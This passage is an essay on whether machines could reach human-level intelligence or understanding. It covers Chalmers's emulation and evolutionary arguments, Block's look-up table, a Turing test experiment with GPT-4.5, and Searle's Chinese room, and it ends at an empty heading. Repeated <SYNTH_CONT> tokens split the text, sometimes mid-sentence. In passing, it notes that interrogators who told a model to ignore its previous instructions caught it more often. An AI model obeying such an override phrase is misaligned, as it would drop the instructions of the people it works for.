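"Defeaters" are disasters, lack of interest and deliberate prevention. "Before long" means within centuries, and Chalmers thought human-level AI was somewhat more likely than not to arrive before 2100. These parts of the argument are forecasts, so someone who expects brain emulation to take ten thousand years must reject the argument as he states it. But they can accept a version without dates: the brain is a machine, a machine of that kind can in principle be emulated, and an emulation would have human-level intelligence.

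Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact in lawful ways. Every organ other than the brain seems to be one. An opponent could argue that something non-physical also affects the brain and can't be emulated. Chalmers has some sympathy for the view that consciousness is non-physical, but he sees little evidence for this stronger claim. He does not consider the matter settled, however.

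An emulation would be intelligent almost by definition, because it behaves much as the brain does and Chalmers stipulates that intelligence is to be judged by behaviour. This leaves open whether it would understand or feel anything.

The argument therefore depends on the claim that we could emulate the brain. Chalmers argues that a computer can simulate microphysical processes as closely as we like, and that simulating a machine's microphysics closely enough emulates the machine. The physicist Roger Penrose believes the first premise is false. Even if it is, Chalmers argues, an artificial system doesn't have to be a digital computer, so engineers might build a device that exploits whatever special physics the brain uses. This reply supports the possibility of an intelligent artefact, but not of an intelligent digital computer, which is what Turing asked about.

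### Can a computer simulate any physical system?

Chalmers's claim about microphysics is close to the physical Church-Turing thesis. The physicist David Deutsch gave a famous statement of it in 1985, in the paper that introduced the universal quantum computer. According to his principle, a universal computing machine that works by finite means can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. If he is right, we can argue for human-level AI without knowing any neuroscience:

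1. A universal computer can simulate any finite physical system.
2. A person, together with as much of the surroundings as matters, is a finite physical system.
3. A good enough simulation of a person would have that person's cognitive abilities.
4. So a universal computer could have human-level intelligence.

Deutsch's word "perfectly" is too strong for an ordinary digital computer, because physical quantities can vary continuously and such a computer works in discrete steps. That is partly why he turned to quantum computers. But a quantum computer can compute only the functions that a Turing machine can, and an ordinary computer can simulate one as accurately as we like, given enough time and memory. A general description of 300 qubits, the quantum computer's units of memory, takes 2³⁰⁰ numbers, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A simulation that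 needed such a description would be possible in principle but intractable in practice. Whether simulating a brain would require one depends on how much quantum detail matters to thinking, and most neuroscientists suspect that very little does.

The physical Church-Turing thesis is a conjecture about physics, and it could be false even if the ordinary Church-Turing thesis, which is about what can be computed by following rules, is true. It has good support because computers can approximate the known laws of physics well. But physicists still lack a complete theory, especially of gravity at the quantum scale. Penrose thinks the missing part is non-computable and that the brain uses it.

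A counterexample would be a physical process that reliably did something no Turing machine can do, such as solving the halting problem. Theorists have described one in which a computer runs for an infinite time while an observer on another path waits only a finite time, which is possible in some of the curved spacetimes that Einstein's equations allow. Suppose the computer searched for an even number greater than two that is not the sum of two primes, and sent a signal if it found one. If no signal had come by a certain moment, the observer would know that no such number exists. Nobody knows whether our universe contains a region where this could happen, or whether anyone could use it.

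Randomness alone would not be a counterexample. No program can predict the clicks of a Geiger counter, but a simulation with a source of random numbers can produce clicks with the same odds, and an emulated person would not need the same random noise as the original. A real counterexample would also be hard to recognise by observation alone, because a program could produce any finite set of correct answers from a stored list. We would need a well-tested theory that predicted the process. Even then, the process would threaten the argument for AI only if brains used it.

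### How far brain emulation has come

Nobody plans to simulate a brain atom by atom. The practical hope is that a much coarser simulation would be enough. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and something like 100 trillion synapses, the connections through which neurons affect one another. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, give rough costs for simulating a single neuron at different levels of detail. Multiplying these by 10¹¹ neurons gives the cost for a whole brain in real time:

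| Model of the neuron | Operations per second for one neuron | For a human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Very simple | 1,000 | 10¹⁴ |
| Electrically realistic | 1.2 million | about 10¹⁷ |
| Realistic, with each neuron divided into many parts | about 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | about 10²⁰ to 10²¹ |

The fastest supercomputers of the mid-2020s perform more than 10¹⁸ operations per second. That is enough in theory for the first two rows, although the figures don't include the time it takes to move data around the machine.

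Finding out what to simulate is harder. In 1986 biologists published the wiring of the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, and decades later simulations still reproduced only parts of its behaviour. In 2024 an international team published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Other researchers used this wiring to build a simulation with very simple neurons. When they activated the simulated neurons that detect sugar, the model correctly predicted which other neurons take part in feeding. In 2025 a large American project mapped some 200,000 cells and 500 million synapses in a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. The same year, American and Japanese researchers simulated a whole mouse cortex, with about nine million neurons, on the Fugaku supercomputer. They built the simulation from general data about types of cells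 and their connections, so it was not a copy of any particular mouse's brain.

None of these projects emulated a mammal's brain. The human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as the fly's and around two million times as many synapses. A wiring diagram also leaves out much that may matter, such as how strong each connection is, how it changes with learning and which chemicals spread between cells. A sceptical writer in The New Atlantis asks which physical properties of the brain a complete simulation of the mind may omit, and nobody knows yet. This uncertainty is a good reason to doubt any timetable for emulation, but if the physical Church-Turing thesis is true, a simulation would work at some level of detail.

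### The evolutionary argument

Evolution produced human intelligence without understanding anything about it. Chalmers argues from this:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, mechanically and without miracles.
2. If evolution did so, we can produce human-level AI (before long).
3. So, absent defeaters, there will be human-level AI (before long).

The argument that engineers could match what evolution did rests on their ability to look ahead, which evolution lacks. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared the case to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people managed it. But the argument assumes that evolution didn't need extraordinary luck to produce intelligence, and Shulman and Bostrom point out that our own existence is poor evidence for this. They compare the hypothesis of "Non-hard Intelligence", under which most planets with life go on to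 produce human-level intelligence, with "Hard Intelligence", under which only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. Under either hypothesis, anyone who is around to ask will find that evolution produced their ancestors, which is an observation selection effect.

How much we can infer from our existence depends on unsettled rules for reasoning about observers, which Shulman and Bostrom illustrate with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers of some relevant kind. Everyone would be in the first ten rooms after heads, but only one person in a hundred would be after tails, so heads is now a hundred times as likely as tails. If you add the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence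 also favours hypotheses with more observers. There are a hundred times as many observers after tails, so the two effects cancel and the odds are even again.

What we can conclude from our own evolution depends heavily on which rule we use. The Self-Indication Assumption favours Non-hard Intelligence by a factor of about 10¹⁰⁰⁰, because that hypothesis gives the universe many more observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom admit that some people will object to settling a factual question almost entirely by abstract reasoning. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption alone, the fact that we evolved favours neither hypothesis, so we have to look at the details of Earth's history.

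Evolution took some of the steps toward intelligence more than once. The selection effect guarantees that every step on the way to us happened, but not that any happened twice. Our last common ancestor with the octopus was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses separately evolved good memories and tool use. Crows and elephants also became clever independently. So it was probably not extremely difficult to get from a primitive nervous system to a fairly clever animal. But all these animals inherited their nervous systems from a common ancestor, no other lineage has reached our level, and an octopus's way of thinking might not scale up to it.

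The time at which people appeared is another clue to how many hard steps their evolution required. If you have one hour to open several locks by trial and error, and some would normally take far longer, you will rarely succeed. When you do, the hard locks will all have taken about the same time, however hard each one is, and about that much time will be left at the end. Many hard locks would therefore leave very little time. Earth had perhaps a billion habitable years left when people appeared. In a model by the economist Robin Hanson, if there had been seven hard steps, only 21 per cent of the planets that produced intelligence would have done so as early as ours. The model also makes it very unlikely that more than one hard step occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. It limits the number of hard steps but not their difficulty.

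Rerunning evolution on a computer would be a brute-force way to apply this argument. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that repeating a billion years of nervous-system evolution in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. An engineer could avoid much of evolution's waste, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether that would reduce the computation by a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵.

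All these doubts concern how hard intelligence is to find. Even if Hard Intelligence were true, humans would still show that a physical system can have human-level intelligence. The selection effect therefore weakens the evolutionary argument as a forecast, but not as an argument for possibility. However, evolution produced an animal, so we again need something like the physical Church-Turing thesis to conclude that a digital computer could also have human-level intelligence.

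### The universal approximation theorem

Defenders of neural networks sometimes appeal to a mathematical result that looks stronger than any of this. Several mathematicians proved versions of it in 1989. Take any continuous function f, meaning one without sudden jumps, on a closed and bounded range of inputs, and choose any margin of error ε greater than zero. Then there is a network with a single layer of N units between input and output,

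G(x) = Σ aⱼ σ(wⱼ · x + bⱼ), summed over the units j = 1 to N

whose output G(x) is within ε of f(x) for every input x in the range. Here x is a list of numbers, σ is a fixed S-shaped curve, and training can adjust the numbers aⱼ, wⱼ and bⱼ.

The case of one input shows why. A steep S-shaped curve is almost a step. A step up and then a step down a little further on make a block. A row of narrow blocks of the right heights can follow any continuous curve, like the bars of a bar chart.

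The corresponding argument for human-level AI would be:

1. A continuous function on a bounded range of inputs can describe how a person responds to what they have seen and heard.
2. For every such function, some neural network matches it as closely as we like.
3. So some neural network responds as a person would, as closely as we like.

The theorem is beyond dispute, and treating a person as such a function is an acceptable idealisation if the input includes everything the person remembers. But it shows only that some possible network would suffice, and it puts no limit on N. With only a hundred inputs, each divided into ten intervals, the bar-chart method would need 10¹⁰⁰ blocks, so the network might be logically possible but too big to fit in the universe. The property is also not unique to neural networks. Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885 that polynomials, which are sums of terms such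 as 3x² and 5x, can approximate any continuous function on a closed interval, and nobody took this as evidence that polynomials could think.

The theorem also gives no reason to expect that training will find the right network. Training uses a finite number of examples, and many functions fit the same examples. Suppose the inputs 1, 2 and 3 should give the outputs 1, 2 and 3. The function x fits, but so does x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3), and for the input 4 the first gives 4 and the second gives 10. Some network approximates each function, and the theorem does not determine which one training will produce. Training also moves in small steps, so it can get stuck at a setting that no small step improves, even though a much better one exists elsewhere. Experiments and other theorems are needed to establish whether training works well enough. Universal approximation does show that such networks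 are not too simple in form to approximate a complicated continuous function.

### Copies of us, or something else

Of these arguments, only those based on simulating a person or a brain lead directly to a human-like machine. An emulation would share our mechanisms, at the level of detail it copied, and so would share our ways of learning and our mistakes. An emulation of somebody who is bad at mental arithmetic would also be bad at it, even on hardware that adds perfectly.

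Other routes need not produce anything so familiar. Chalmers lists artificial evolution, machine learning and writing the program directly, though he doubts the last will succeed. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that artificial evolution might work best in an environment quite unlike our ancestors', one that rewarded abstract reasoning more than quick reflexes or sharp eyesight. They also think emulation may be the only likely route to a machine that matches us at everything without surpassing us at anything.

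Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023) that emulating the human neurocognitive system is the only way to engineer human-level intelligence, and that this system is too complex to model. Rapaport replies in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024) that emulation is one possible route and not the goal. He distinguishes emulating a process, which means following the same steps, from simulating it, which requires only the same results. He also notes that people vary, so a machine would only have to fall somewhere within the human range. Landgrebe and Smith explain where they disagree with him and their other critics in *Intelligence. And what computers still can't do* (2024).

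Even an emulation might not stay human-like for long. Making a copy of a brain more accurate would not make it more intelligent, as Chalmers points out, so anyone who wanted more than human ability would have to run the copy faster, link many copies together or alter the design.

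## Is intelligent behaviour enough for intelligence?

Chalmers counted a brain emulation as intelligent because it would behave as a brain does. Turing's imitation game depends on the same idea, that a machine is intelligent if it converses as well as a person, whatever goes on inside it. We can call this the behavioural criterion. The philosopher Ned Block, one of the criterion's leading critics, writes that Turing wanted a definition that would apply to people, machines and anything else intelligent. A definition that mentioned neurons would have excluded computers from the start.

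In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007) explains the dispute by comparing a cold with fluency in Italian. A cold has a hidden cause, so a boy who wants to miss school can fake the symptoms. But someone who chats for an hour in perfect Italian can't be faking fluency, because being fluent means talking like that. Supporters of the behavioural criterion think intelligence is like fluency, and its critics think it is like a cold.

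### GPT-4.5 plays the imitation game

For decades no machine played Turing's game well enough to make the dispute urgent. Then *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported an experiment with 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In each game, an interrogator used a split screen to exchange typed messages with another participant and a machine, both of which tried to seem human. After five minutes at most, the interrogator had to say which was the person. The researchers analysed 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages.

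They tested three language models: OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and older GPT-4o, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. In the basic prompt, they told a model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave it background information such as recent news. A longer prompt added the persona of a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, uses some slang, leaves out apostrophes, mostly replies in fewer than five words and doesn't show much knowledge of the world. They chose this persona because it had done best in an earlier trial. They also delayed the models' messages to imitate the time a person takes to read, think and type.

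For comparison they included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that works by simple rules. It looks for key words, so if someone types a sentence about their father, it may ask what else comes to mind when they think of their father. The table gives the percentage of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the human:

| Machine | Students | Prolific participants | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
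| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| LLaMa with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| LLaMa without persona | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17 | 25 | 21 |

Interrogators who guessed at random would have chosen the machine as the human half the time. In both groups, they chose GPT-4.5 with the persona significantly more often than that, so they found it more convincing than the real people it played against. ELIZA's low score shows that they weren't just guessing. Turing forecast that interrogators would be right no more than 70 per cent of the time after five minutes. GPT-4.5 met that standard even without the persona, when interrogators were right in 64 per cent of games.

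It is less clear what GPT-4.5 was good at. Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. When they judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something, their verdicts were more accurate than most, so showing too much knowledge could reveal a machine. Jones and Bergen conclude that the game directly tests how human-like a machine seems, and that it should be only one kind of evidence about intelligence. They don't think superficial tricks can fully explain the result, because the machine had to seem more human than a real person each time. But an interrogator who judges by style might easily pick a good imitation of a bored teenager as the human over a real person who types carefully, and some interrogators picked ELIZA because they thought an AI wouldn't be so rude.

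A longer game with expert interrogators and prizes for correct answers would be a harder test. But Block objects that even a perfect score on a perfect test would not guarantee intelligence.

### A reply for every conversation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) begins by improving the behavioural criterion for intelligence. Human judges may be too easily fooled, or may reject an intelligent machine because its style seems mechanical, so he assumes, for the sake of argument, that we can define a "sensible" reply without a judge. He also asks only what a system is capable of, to allow for people who are paralysed or don't want to answer. On the improved criterion, a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to anything anyone might say to it.

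This version avoids the usual objections to behaviourism, the view that mental states are just tendencies to behave in certain ways. A good actor can behave as if in pain without being in pain, but it is hard to see how something with no intelligence could pretend perfectly to be intelligent.

Block's answer is a machine that works like this:

1. A huge team of programmers lists every conversation that someone could type in an hour and in which one party's replies are all sensible. The list is finite, because there are only so many things anyone can type in an hour. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might always answer as Block's Aunt Bertha would.
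2. The interrogator types a sentence, A. The machine finds all the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The interrogator types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence, and so on until the hour is up.

The machine would reply sensibly to anything, yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun beforehand. Block compares the machine to someone who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and does well by copying each one's moves against the other. Anyone who discovered the method would stop thinking the player was a genius.

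In 1956 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and the computer scientist John McCarthy had already pointed out that a machine with a stored response to every possible input could satisfy Turing's criterion. Block developed the idea and extended it beyond conversation. Suppose a robot's eyes deliver pictures made of black and white dots, like newspaper photographs. There are only finitely many such pictures, so there are only finitely many sequences of them in a given time. In principle, programmers could store a suitable movement for every sequence, and the robot would behave as intelligently as a person in every situation.

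### How big would the table be?

No such table could exist in our universe. Suppose a conversation is 1,000 words long, and each word comes from a vocabulary of 10,000. The number of possible sequences is 10,000 multiplied by itself 1,000 times:

(10⁴)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰⁰

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. If every atom could store a whole conversation, the table would still need 10³⁹²⁰ universes.

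Most of these sequences are nonsense, but leaving those out doesn't help much. Block estimated that an hour's test would still allow 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, assuming a hundred sentences with 10¹⁵ meaningful possibilities for each. A branching version of the table saves more space by storing one reply to each thing the interrogator might say. Only the interrogator's fifty sentences then multiply the possibilities, which still leaves about 10⁷⁵⁰ conversations.

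Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a test a machine could pass by looking up memorized replies. He estimates that a word of English carries about five bits of information and that people speak about 200 words a minute, which makes nearly 17 bits a second. Each extra second of conversation therefore multiplies the number of possibilities by about 100,000. A memory as big as the universe, storing one bit in every Planck volume (a cube about 10⁻³⁵ metres across), would run out after 37 seconds, and making it ten times as wide would add only 0.6 seconds. A machine that size would also take billions of years to fetch a reply, because no signal travels faster than light. Allowing for this delay reduces the limit to about 27 seconds. With a more realistic storage density, a memory a mile in radius would last less than six seconds, and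 Shieber's blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) calls a test that short "no Turing Test at all".

A smaller table could hold only the most likely conversations, but the machine would then need luck to pass. If it had replies ready for half of the things an interrogator might say at each turn, and she chose what to say at random, it would have about one chance in a million of lasting twenty turns. Shieber compares the test to an interactive proof in computer science, in which a questioner can become as confident as she likes, though never certain, by asking enough unpredictable questions. He accepts that Block's machine is conceivable and that passing the test therefore does not logically guarantee intelligence. But given some very weak assumptions about what is physically possible, he thinks passing is statistical proof that a machine does more than look up answers.

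This depends on the questions being hard to predict, and small talk about someone's day is fairly predictable. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, the interrogators who said something strange or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions were the most accurate.

A machine that fits within physical limits must therefore produce an enormous number of suitable replies from a much smaller store, which it can do only by using regularities in language and in the world. For example, a table of the products of all pairs of numbers of up to ten digits would have about 10²⁰ entries, but the method of long multiplication fits on a page. If a small device gives the right answer to every pair we try, it is almost certainly calculating. But a pocket calculator does this, and nobody thinks it is intelligent. The limit on size rules out pure look-up, but there may be other ways to talk sensibly without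 thinking, and Shieber leaves that possibility open.

The table is also a computer program, though a very long one, because it is finite. So for any test of fixed length, there is a possible program that replies as a person might, which means that passing is computable. Someone who thinks no machine could pass would have to argue that every program capable of passing would be too big or too slow to exist, and nobody has proved that.

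### Does the size matter?

Block considered the objection that his machine would be too large to build, and replied that it only had to be logically possible, not feasible. He understands the behavioural criterion as a definition of intelligence. If intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly, then anything with that capacity must be intelligent, including things that could never exist, so one conceivable exception is enough to refute the definition.

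Block credits the philosopher Daniel Dennett with one way to save the criterion, which is to require that the machine produce its replies without an exponential explosion, meaning that the resources it needs must not multiply with every further step. Block replied that this gives up the main point of the criterion, because it makes intelligence depend partly on what happens inside the machine. He also thought the condition was ambiguous. If a machine only has to put off the explosion until the test is over, some compact version of his table might qualify. If it has to avoid the explosion entirely, people might not qualify, since our brains may only put it off.

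The philosopher Tim Maudlin restated Block's position in February 2026, in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a Daily Nous blog post about a *Nature* commentary that credited existing AI systems with general intelligence. Maudlin agrees that the table would be bigger than the visible universe but says its size is beside the point. He argues that once we know an unintelligent system could produce the right behaviour, it is an open question how big the system has to be. In his view, language models show that an unintelligent system with generally good output can be quite small.

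Maudlin and Block are right about the definition, but Maudlin's remark about language models assumes that they are unintelligent. The table proves only that some conceivable system could behave intelligently without being intelligent. Whether a particular language model is such a system depends on how it works.

Maudlin also argues that when we infer intelligence from behaviour, we should use everything we know. A glance is enough to recognise fruit in a shop, but not if we know that many people have been making imitation fruit. Similarly, when another person talks sensibly, we know that a human brain is producing the words, but when a computer does, we know that engineers built it and that it never grew up or went to school. He does not think it is biased to take this into account. He would more readily credit a silicon alien with intelligence than a computer, because the alien would presumably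 have evolved.

This is a good reason to demand more evidence from a language model than from a human stranger. A language model is trained to predict what people write, so it is less surprising that it sounds like a person than it would be if an alien did. But if all the evidence counts, so does Shieber's calculation, which rules out the look-up table that Maudlin's own example depends on.

### Which mechanisms would disqualify a machine?

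Block does not think a machine has to work as we do to be intelligent. He imagines that we meet Martians, trade with them and enjoy their films, and then discover that their minds process information quite differently from ours. He says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to decide that they weren't intelligent after all. He claims only that at least one kind of mechanism is not good enough. The table lacks a certain "richness" of processing, which may have something to do with applying general principles of learning and problem-solving, but he admits that he can't say much more than that.

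Block was less convincing when he tried to extend the list. He suggested that a robot might not be thinking if it used an internal description of your psychology to work out what you would say next. The same doubt would apply to a robot that calculated the behaviour of your neurons, which is what a brain emulation does. If he was right, the emulation argument would establish only intelligent behaviour. But he only sketched an argument, and Shieber reports that Block later said the suggestion about the robot went too far.

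Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, object that people who dismiss language models as "just" next-word predictors rarely say what the models lack. They parody this common dismissal by calling humans "just next-child producers", because evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants. Selection by that simple standard produced brains that can do mathematics, so a simple training objective need not produce a simple system. Predicting the next word of a detective story, for instance, might require working out who did it. They add that predicting text is often not the models' only training, because companies usually train them further with human ratings and automatic checks of their answers.

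They also discuss the claim that a language model is "just a machine". The claim follows if cognition is human by definition, but only because of that definition. Biologists once treated emotion and self-awareness as uniquely human, and learned a lot by considering whether other animals had them too.

A third version, the closest to Block's table, is that language models merely repeat what they have memorised. Hussain and colleagues say that critics often fail to show how much a model relies on memory, or why relying on memory rules out thinking, given that people do it too. Evidence could settle the first point in particular cases. For example, if a model solves a well-known puzzle but fails when the numbers are changed, it was probably remembering the answer.

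These replies show that "just a predictor" is a poor argument, but they don't show that language models think, and Hussain and colleagues don't claim that the models do. Evolution shows that a simple objective can lead to intelligence, but whether predicting text has done so remains open. Hussain and colleagues also exempt from their criticism arguments that name something the models lack, such as Searle's claim that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding.

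Block's argument shows that intelligence is not the same as intelligent behaviour, but he never concluded that machines can't be intelligent. He expected that if we ever built an intelligent machine, it would have its own mechanisms for learning and solving problems. Its intelligence would then belong to it and not to its programmers, just as ours belongs to us and not to our parents. His argument doesn't rule out human-level ability either, since his imaginary robot could do everything people can do.

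## Can a machine that manipulates symbols understand anything?

Block objected only to giant look-up tables, but John Searle argued that no computer could understand anything just by running a program, however good its answers were. He was responding to some researchers' claim that programs like one developed by Roger Schank's group at Yale in the late 1970s literally understood stories. Schank's program answered questions about stories set in restaurants. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Most people infer that he didn't eat the hamburger, although they haven't been told so, and the program could make the same inference from a stored "script" of what usually happens in restaurants.

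### The Chinese room

Searle imagines that he is locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, and could not tell it from Japanese or from meaningless squiggles. People outside give him a second batch, with rules in English for matching it to the first, and then a third, with more rules for sending out certain shapes in response to certain shapes that come in. Unknown to him, they call the first batch a script, the second a story, the third questions, the rules the program, and the shapes he sends out answers.

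After a while he follows the rules so well, and the programmers write them so well, that nobody outside can tell his Chinese answers from a native speaker's. He also gets stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. His answers are equally good in both languages, but he understands all of the English and none of the Chinese. Like him, a computer running the program would only handle symbols according to their shapes. So if following the program doesn't give him an understanding of Chinese, Searle concludes, it doesn't give the computer one either.

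What the computer lacks, in his view, is intentionality, the property of being about something, as a belief about hamburgers is about hamburgers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, he put the argument like this in 1984:

1. Programs are purely formal (they have syntax, meaning rules that apply to symbols because of their shape).
2. Human minds have mental contents (they have semantics, or meaning).
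3. Syntax by itself is neither the same thing as semantics nor enough to produce it.
4. So no program is enough, by itself, to produce a mind.

The room is meant to support the third premise. Several critics object that a running computer is more than syntax. Daniel Dennett points out that a program lying on a shelf can't even add. Chalmers parodies the argument by reasoning that recipes are syntactic, syntax is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake.

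Searle had already argued that the same program could run on very different hardware, such as water pipes, or a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones, so any special powers that one particular computer has can't come from the program. But to run the program, all these devices would have to share an organised pattern of causes and effects. Searle and his critics disagree mainly about whether such a pattern could ever be enough for understanding.

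### What Searle allows

Searle's Chinese room argument grants that a computer could answer in Chinese as well as any native speaker while understanding none of it. He needs the answers to be perfect, because nobody would be surprised that a room giving poor answers didn't understand Chinese. So although people often take the argument to show that computers will never match us, it puts no limit on what they can do and leaves open whether they can reach human-level intelligence. It also doesn't show that such a program exists, since Searle only supposes one. In 2001 the critic Robert Damper called this supposition science fiction and doubted that we could learn anything from it. His objection is much weaker now that GPT-4.5 has done so well at the imitation game.

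Searle also accepts that machines can think, and denies only that having the right program is enough. He says that we are such machines, and that an artefact with a nervous system sufficiently like ours could also think. Martians whose brains were made of something else might think too. In his view, any such thing would need "causal powers" equal to the brain's, though he can't say which powers matter.

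### The systems reply

Supporters of the systems reply compare the man in the room to a computer's processor. He is one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and perhaps the whole system understands Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle finds it hard to believe that a man and some bits of paper could together understand what the man does not. He adds that the man could memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know which symbol meant "hamburger".

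This answer assumes that if Searle doesn't understand Chinese, no part of him does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Jack Copeland thinks this is a mistake. He argues that parts of our brains solve equations when we catch a cricket ball, though most of us couldn't solve those equations ourselves. Another philosopher, David Cole, imagines the people outside asking "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" in Chinese. The answers would not be about Searle's height or breakfast. Cole infers that if running the program creates any understanding, it belongs to somebody other than Searle. If he is right, Searle's ignorance of Chinese is not evidence about whether the program creates understanding.

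Searle's stronger objection is that the systems reply begs the question. The only evidence that the system understands is that it gives the right answers, and he disputes that right answers are enough. He adds that stomachs also process information under some description, so by the same reasoning they would understand too. His critics can reply that they meant only the kind of processing that enables a system to discuss restaurants. The systems reply therefore shows a gap in Searle's argument but gives little reason to think that the room understands.

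### The robot reply

Most of us learned what hamburgers are by seeing and eating them. Supporters of the robot reply would therefore put the computer inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs. Searle notes that they have already conceded that understanding takes more than symbol manipulation. He then imagines himself inside the robot in place of the computer. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera, and some he sends out move the legs, but he doesn't know this, and to him they are just more symbols.

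Jerry Fodor, who helped develop the computational theory of mind that Searle was attacking, agreed that the program was not enough. But he thought Searle had dismissed the robot too quickly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor argued that a man shuffling symbols in a robot's head may connect the symbols to the world in the wrong way, but that this doesn't show every connection is wrong. Nobody has established which connections would be right.

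The robot reply is more promising than the systems reply because it at least proposes something that could give symbols a meaning. To do this, it gives up strong AI in Searle's sense. That seriously damages the theory that the mind is software, but it matters little to the question of whether a machine could understand, since a robot is a machine.

### Water pipes and artificial neurons

Suppose instead that the program simulates every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker, as a brain emulation might. In Searle's version of this case, the man in the room operates a set of water pipes whose connections stand for synapses. He looks up which valves to turn, and the Chinese answers come out at the far end. Searle thinks it obvious that neither the man nor the plumbing understands Chinese. He says the pipes reproduce the pattern of the firings but not the brain's power to produce understanding.

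Paul and Patricia Churchland, two philosophers who distrust this sort of intuition, responded with a thought experiment about a dark room. Someone in the room waves a magnet about, sees no light and concludes that James Clerk Maxwell was wrong to say that light consists of electromagnetic waves. But the waves from a hand-held magnet have far too low a frequency for us to see. Similarly, we might fail to recognise understanding in a system as slow and strange as the pipes. The comparison shows that Searle's intuition could be mistaken, but not that it is, because Maxwell had a well-tested theory to set against appearances and nobody has an equally good theory of understanding.

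The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn posed a harder case for Searle, in which surgeons replace your brain cells one by one with chips that have the same inputs and outputs as the cells. You would go on talking exactly as before, but on Searle's view, Pylyshyn wrote, you would "eventually stop meaning anything by it". You would never report a change, because the chips would send your mouth the same signals as the cells had. Searle could accept this without contradicting himself, but he would then have to say that people could lose all understanding of English while still speaking it fluently and insisting that they understood it.

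### Other minds

One objection to Searle is that we judge by behaviour whether other people understand Chinese, so we should judge computers the same way. Searle answers in only a few lines that the issue is what he attributes to people when he says they understand, not how he knows that they do. He is right that evidence of understanding is different from understanding. He also doesn't rely on behaviour alone. We credit dogs with mental states partly because they have eyes, noses and skin like ours, and he would credit a convincing robot with them too, until he learned that a formal program accounted for everything it did.

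The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a problem about evolution. Natural selection works on what animals do. If a creature without understanding could behave exactly like one with it, understanding would give no advantage, so it is puzzling that it evolved. Searle could answer that evolution had to work with nerve cells, which perhaps can't produce such clever behaviour without also producing understanding, even if silicon can.

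### Fires, rainstorms and sums

Searle also argues more generally that there is no reason to expect a computer simulation of understanding to understand anything. A simulated five-alarm fire won't burn down the neighbourhood, a simulated rainstorm won't leave us drenched, and nobody expects to get milk by simulating lactation.

Arithmetic is the usual counterexample to the claim that a simulation is never the real thing. If a computer simulates a pocket calculator adding 7 and 5, it gets 12, as the calculator would, and so it has done a real calculation. A simulated game of chess can also end in a real checkmate. In a 1961 Russian story by Anatoly Mickevich, 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium and pass binary numbers to one another for four hours. The next day they learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese. The story's hero concludes that even a perfect simulation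 of thinking is not thinking, although the students did translate the sentence.

Chalmers explains the difference using organisational invariants, his term for properties that depend only on how a system's parts interact, not on what the parts are. Any system with the same organisation has the same invariants. Being a calculation seems to be an invariant, while wetness is not.

Searle need not accept the counterexample. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* reports that, on the view of AI he favours, a computer's calculation is "only as-if calculation". He says that a computer that types "4" when somebody asks for 2 plus 2 has no idea that "4" means 4. Yet he also says that his desk adding machine has "calculating capacities". These remarks are consistent if calculating can mean either getting sums right or knowing what numbers are. A simulation still gets sums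 right, which is all that human-level arithmetic requires. The rainstorm comparison can't settle whether a simulation also preserves understanding, because it assumes that understanding is like a rainstorm rather than a sum, which is the point in dispute.

### The symbol grounding problem

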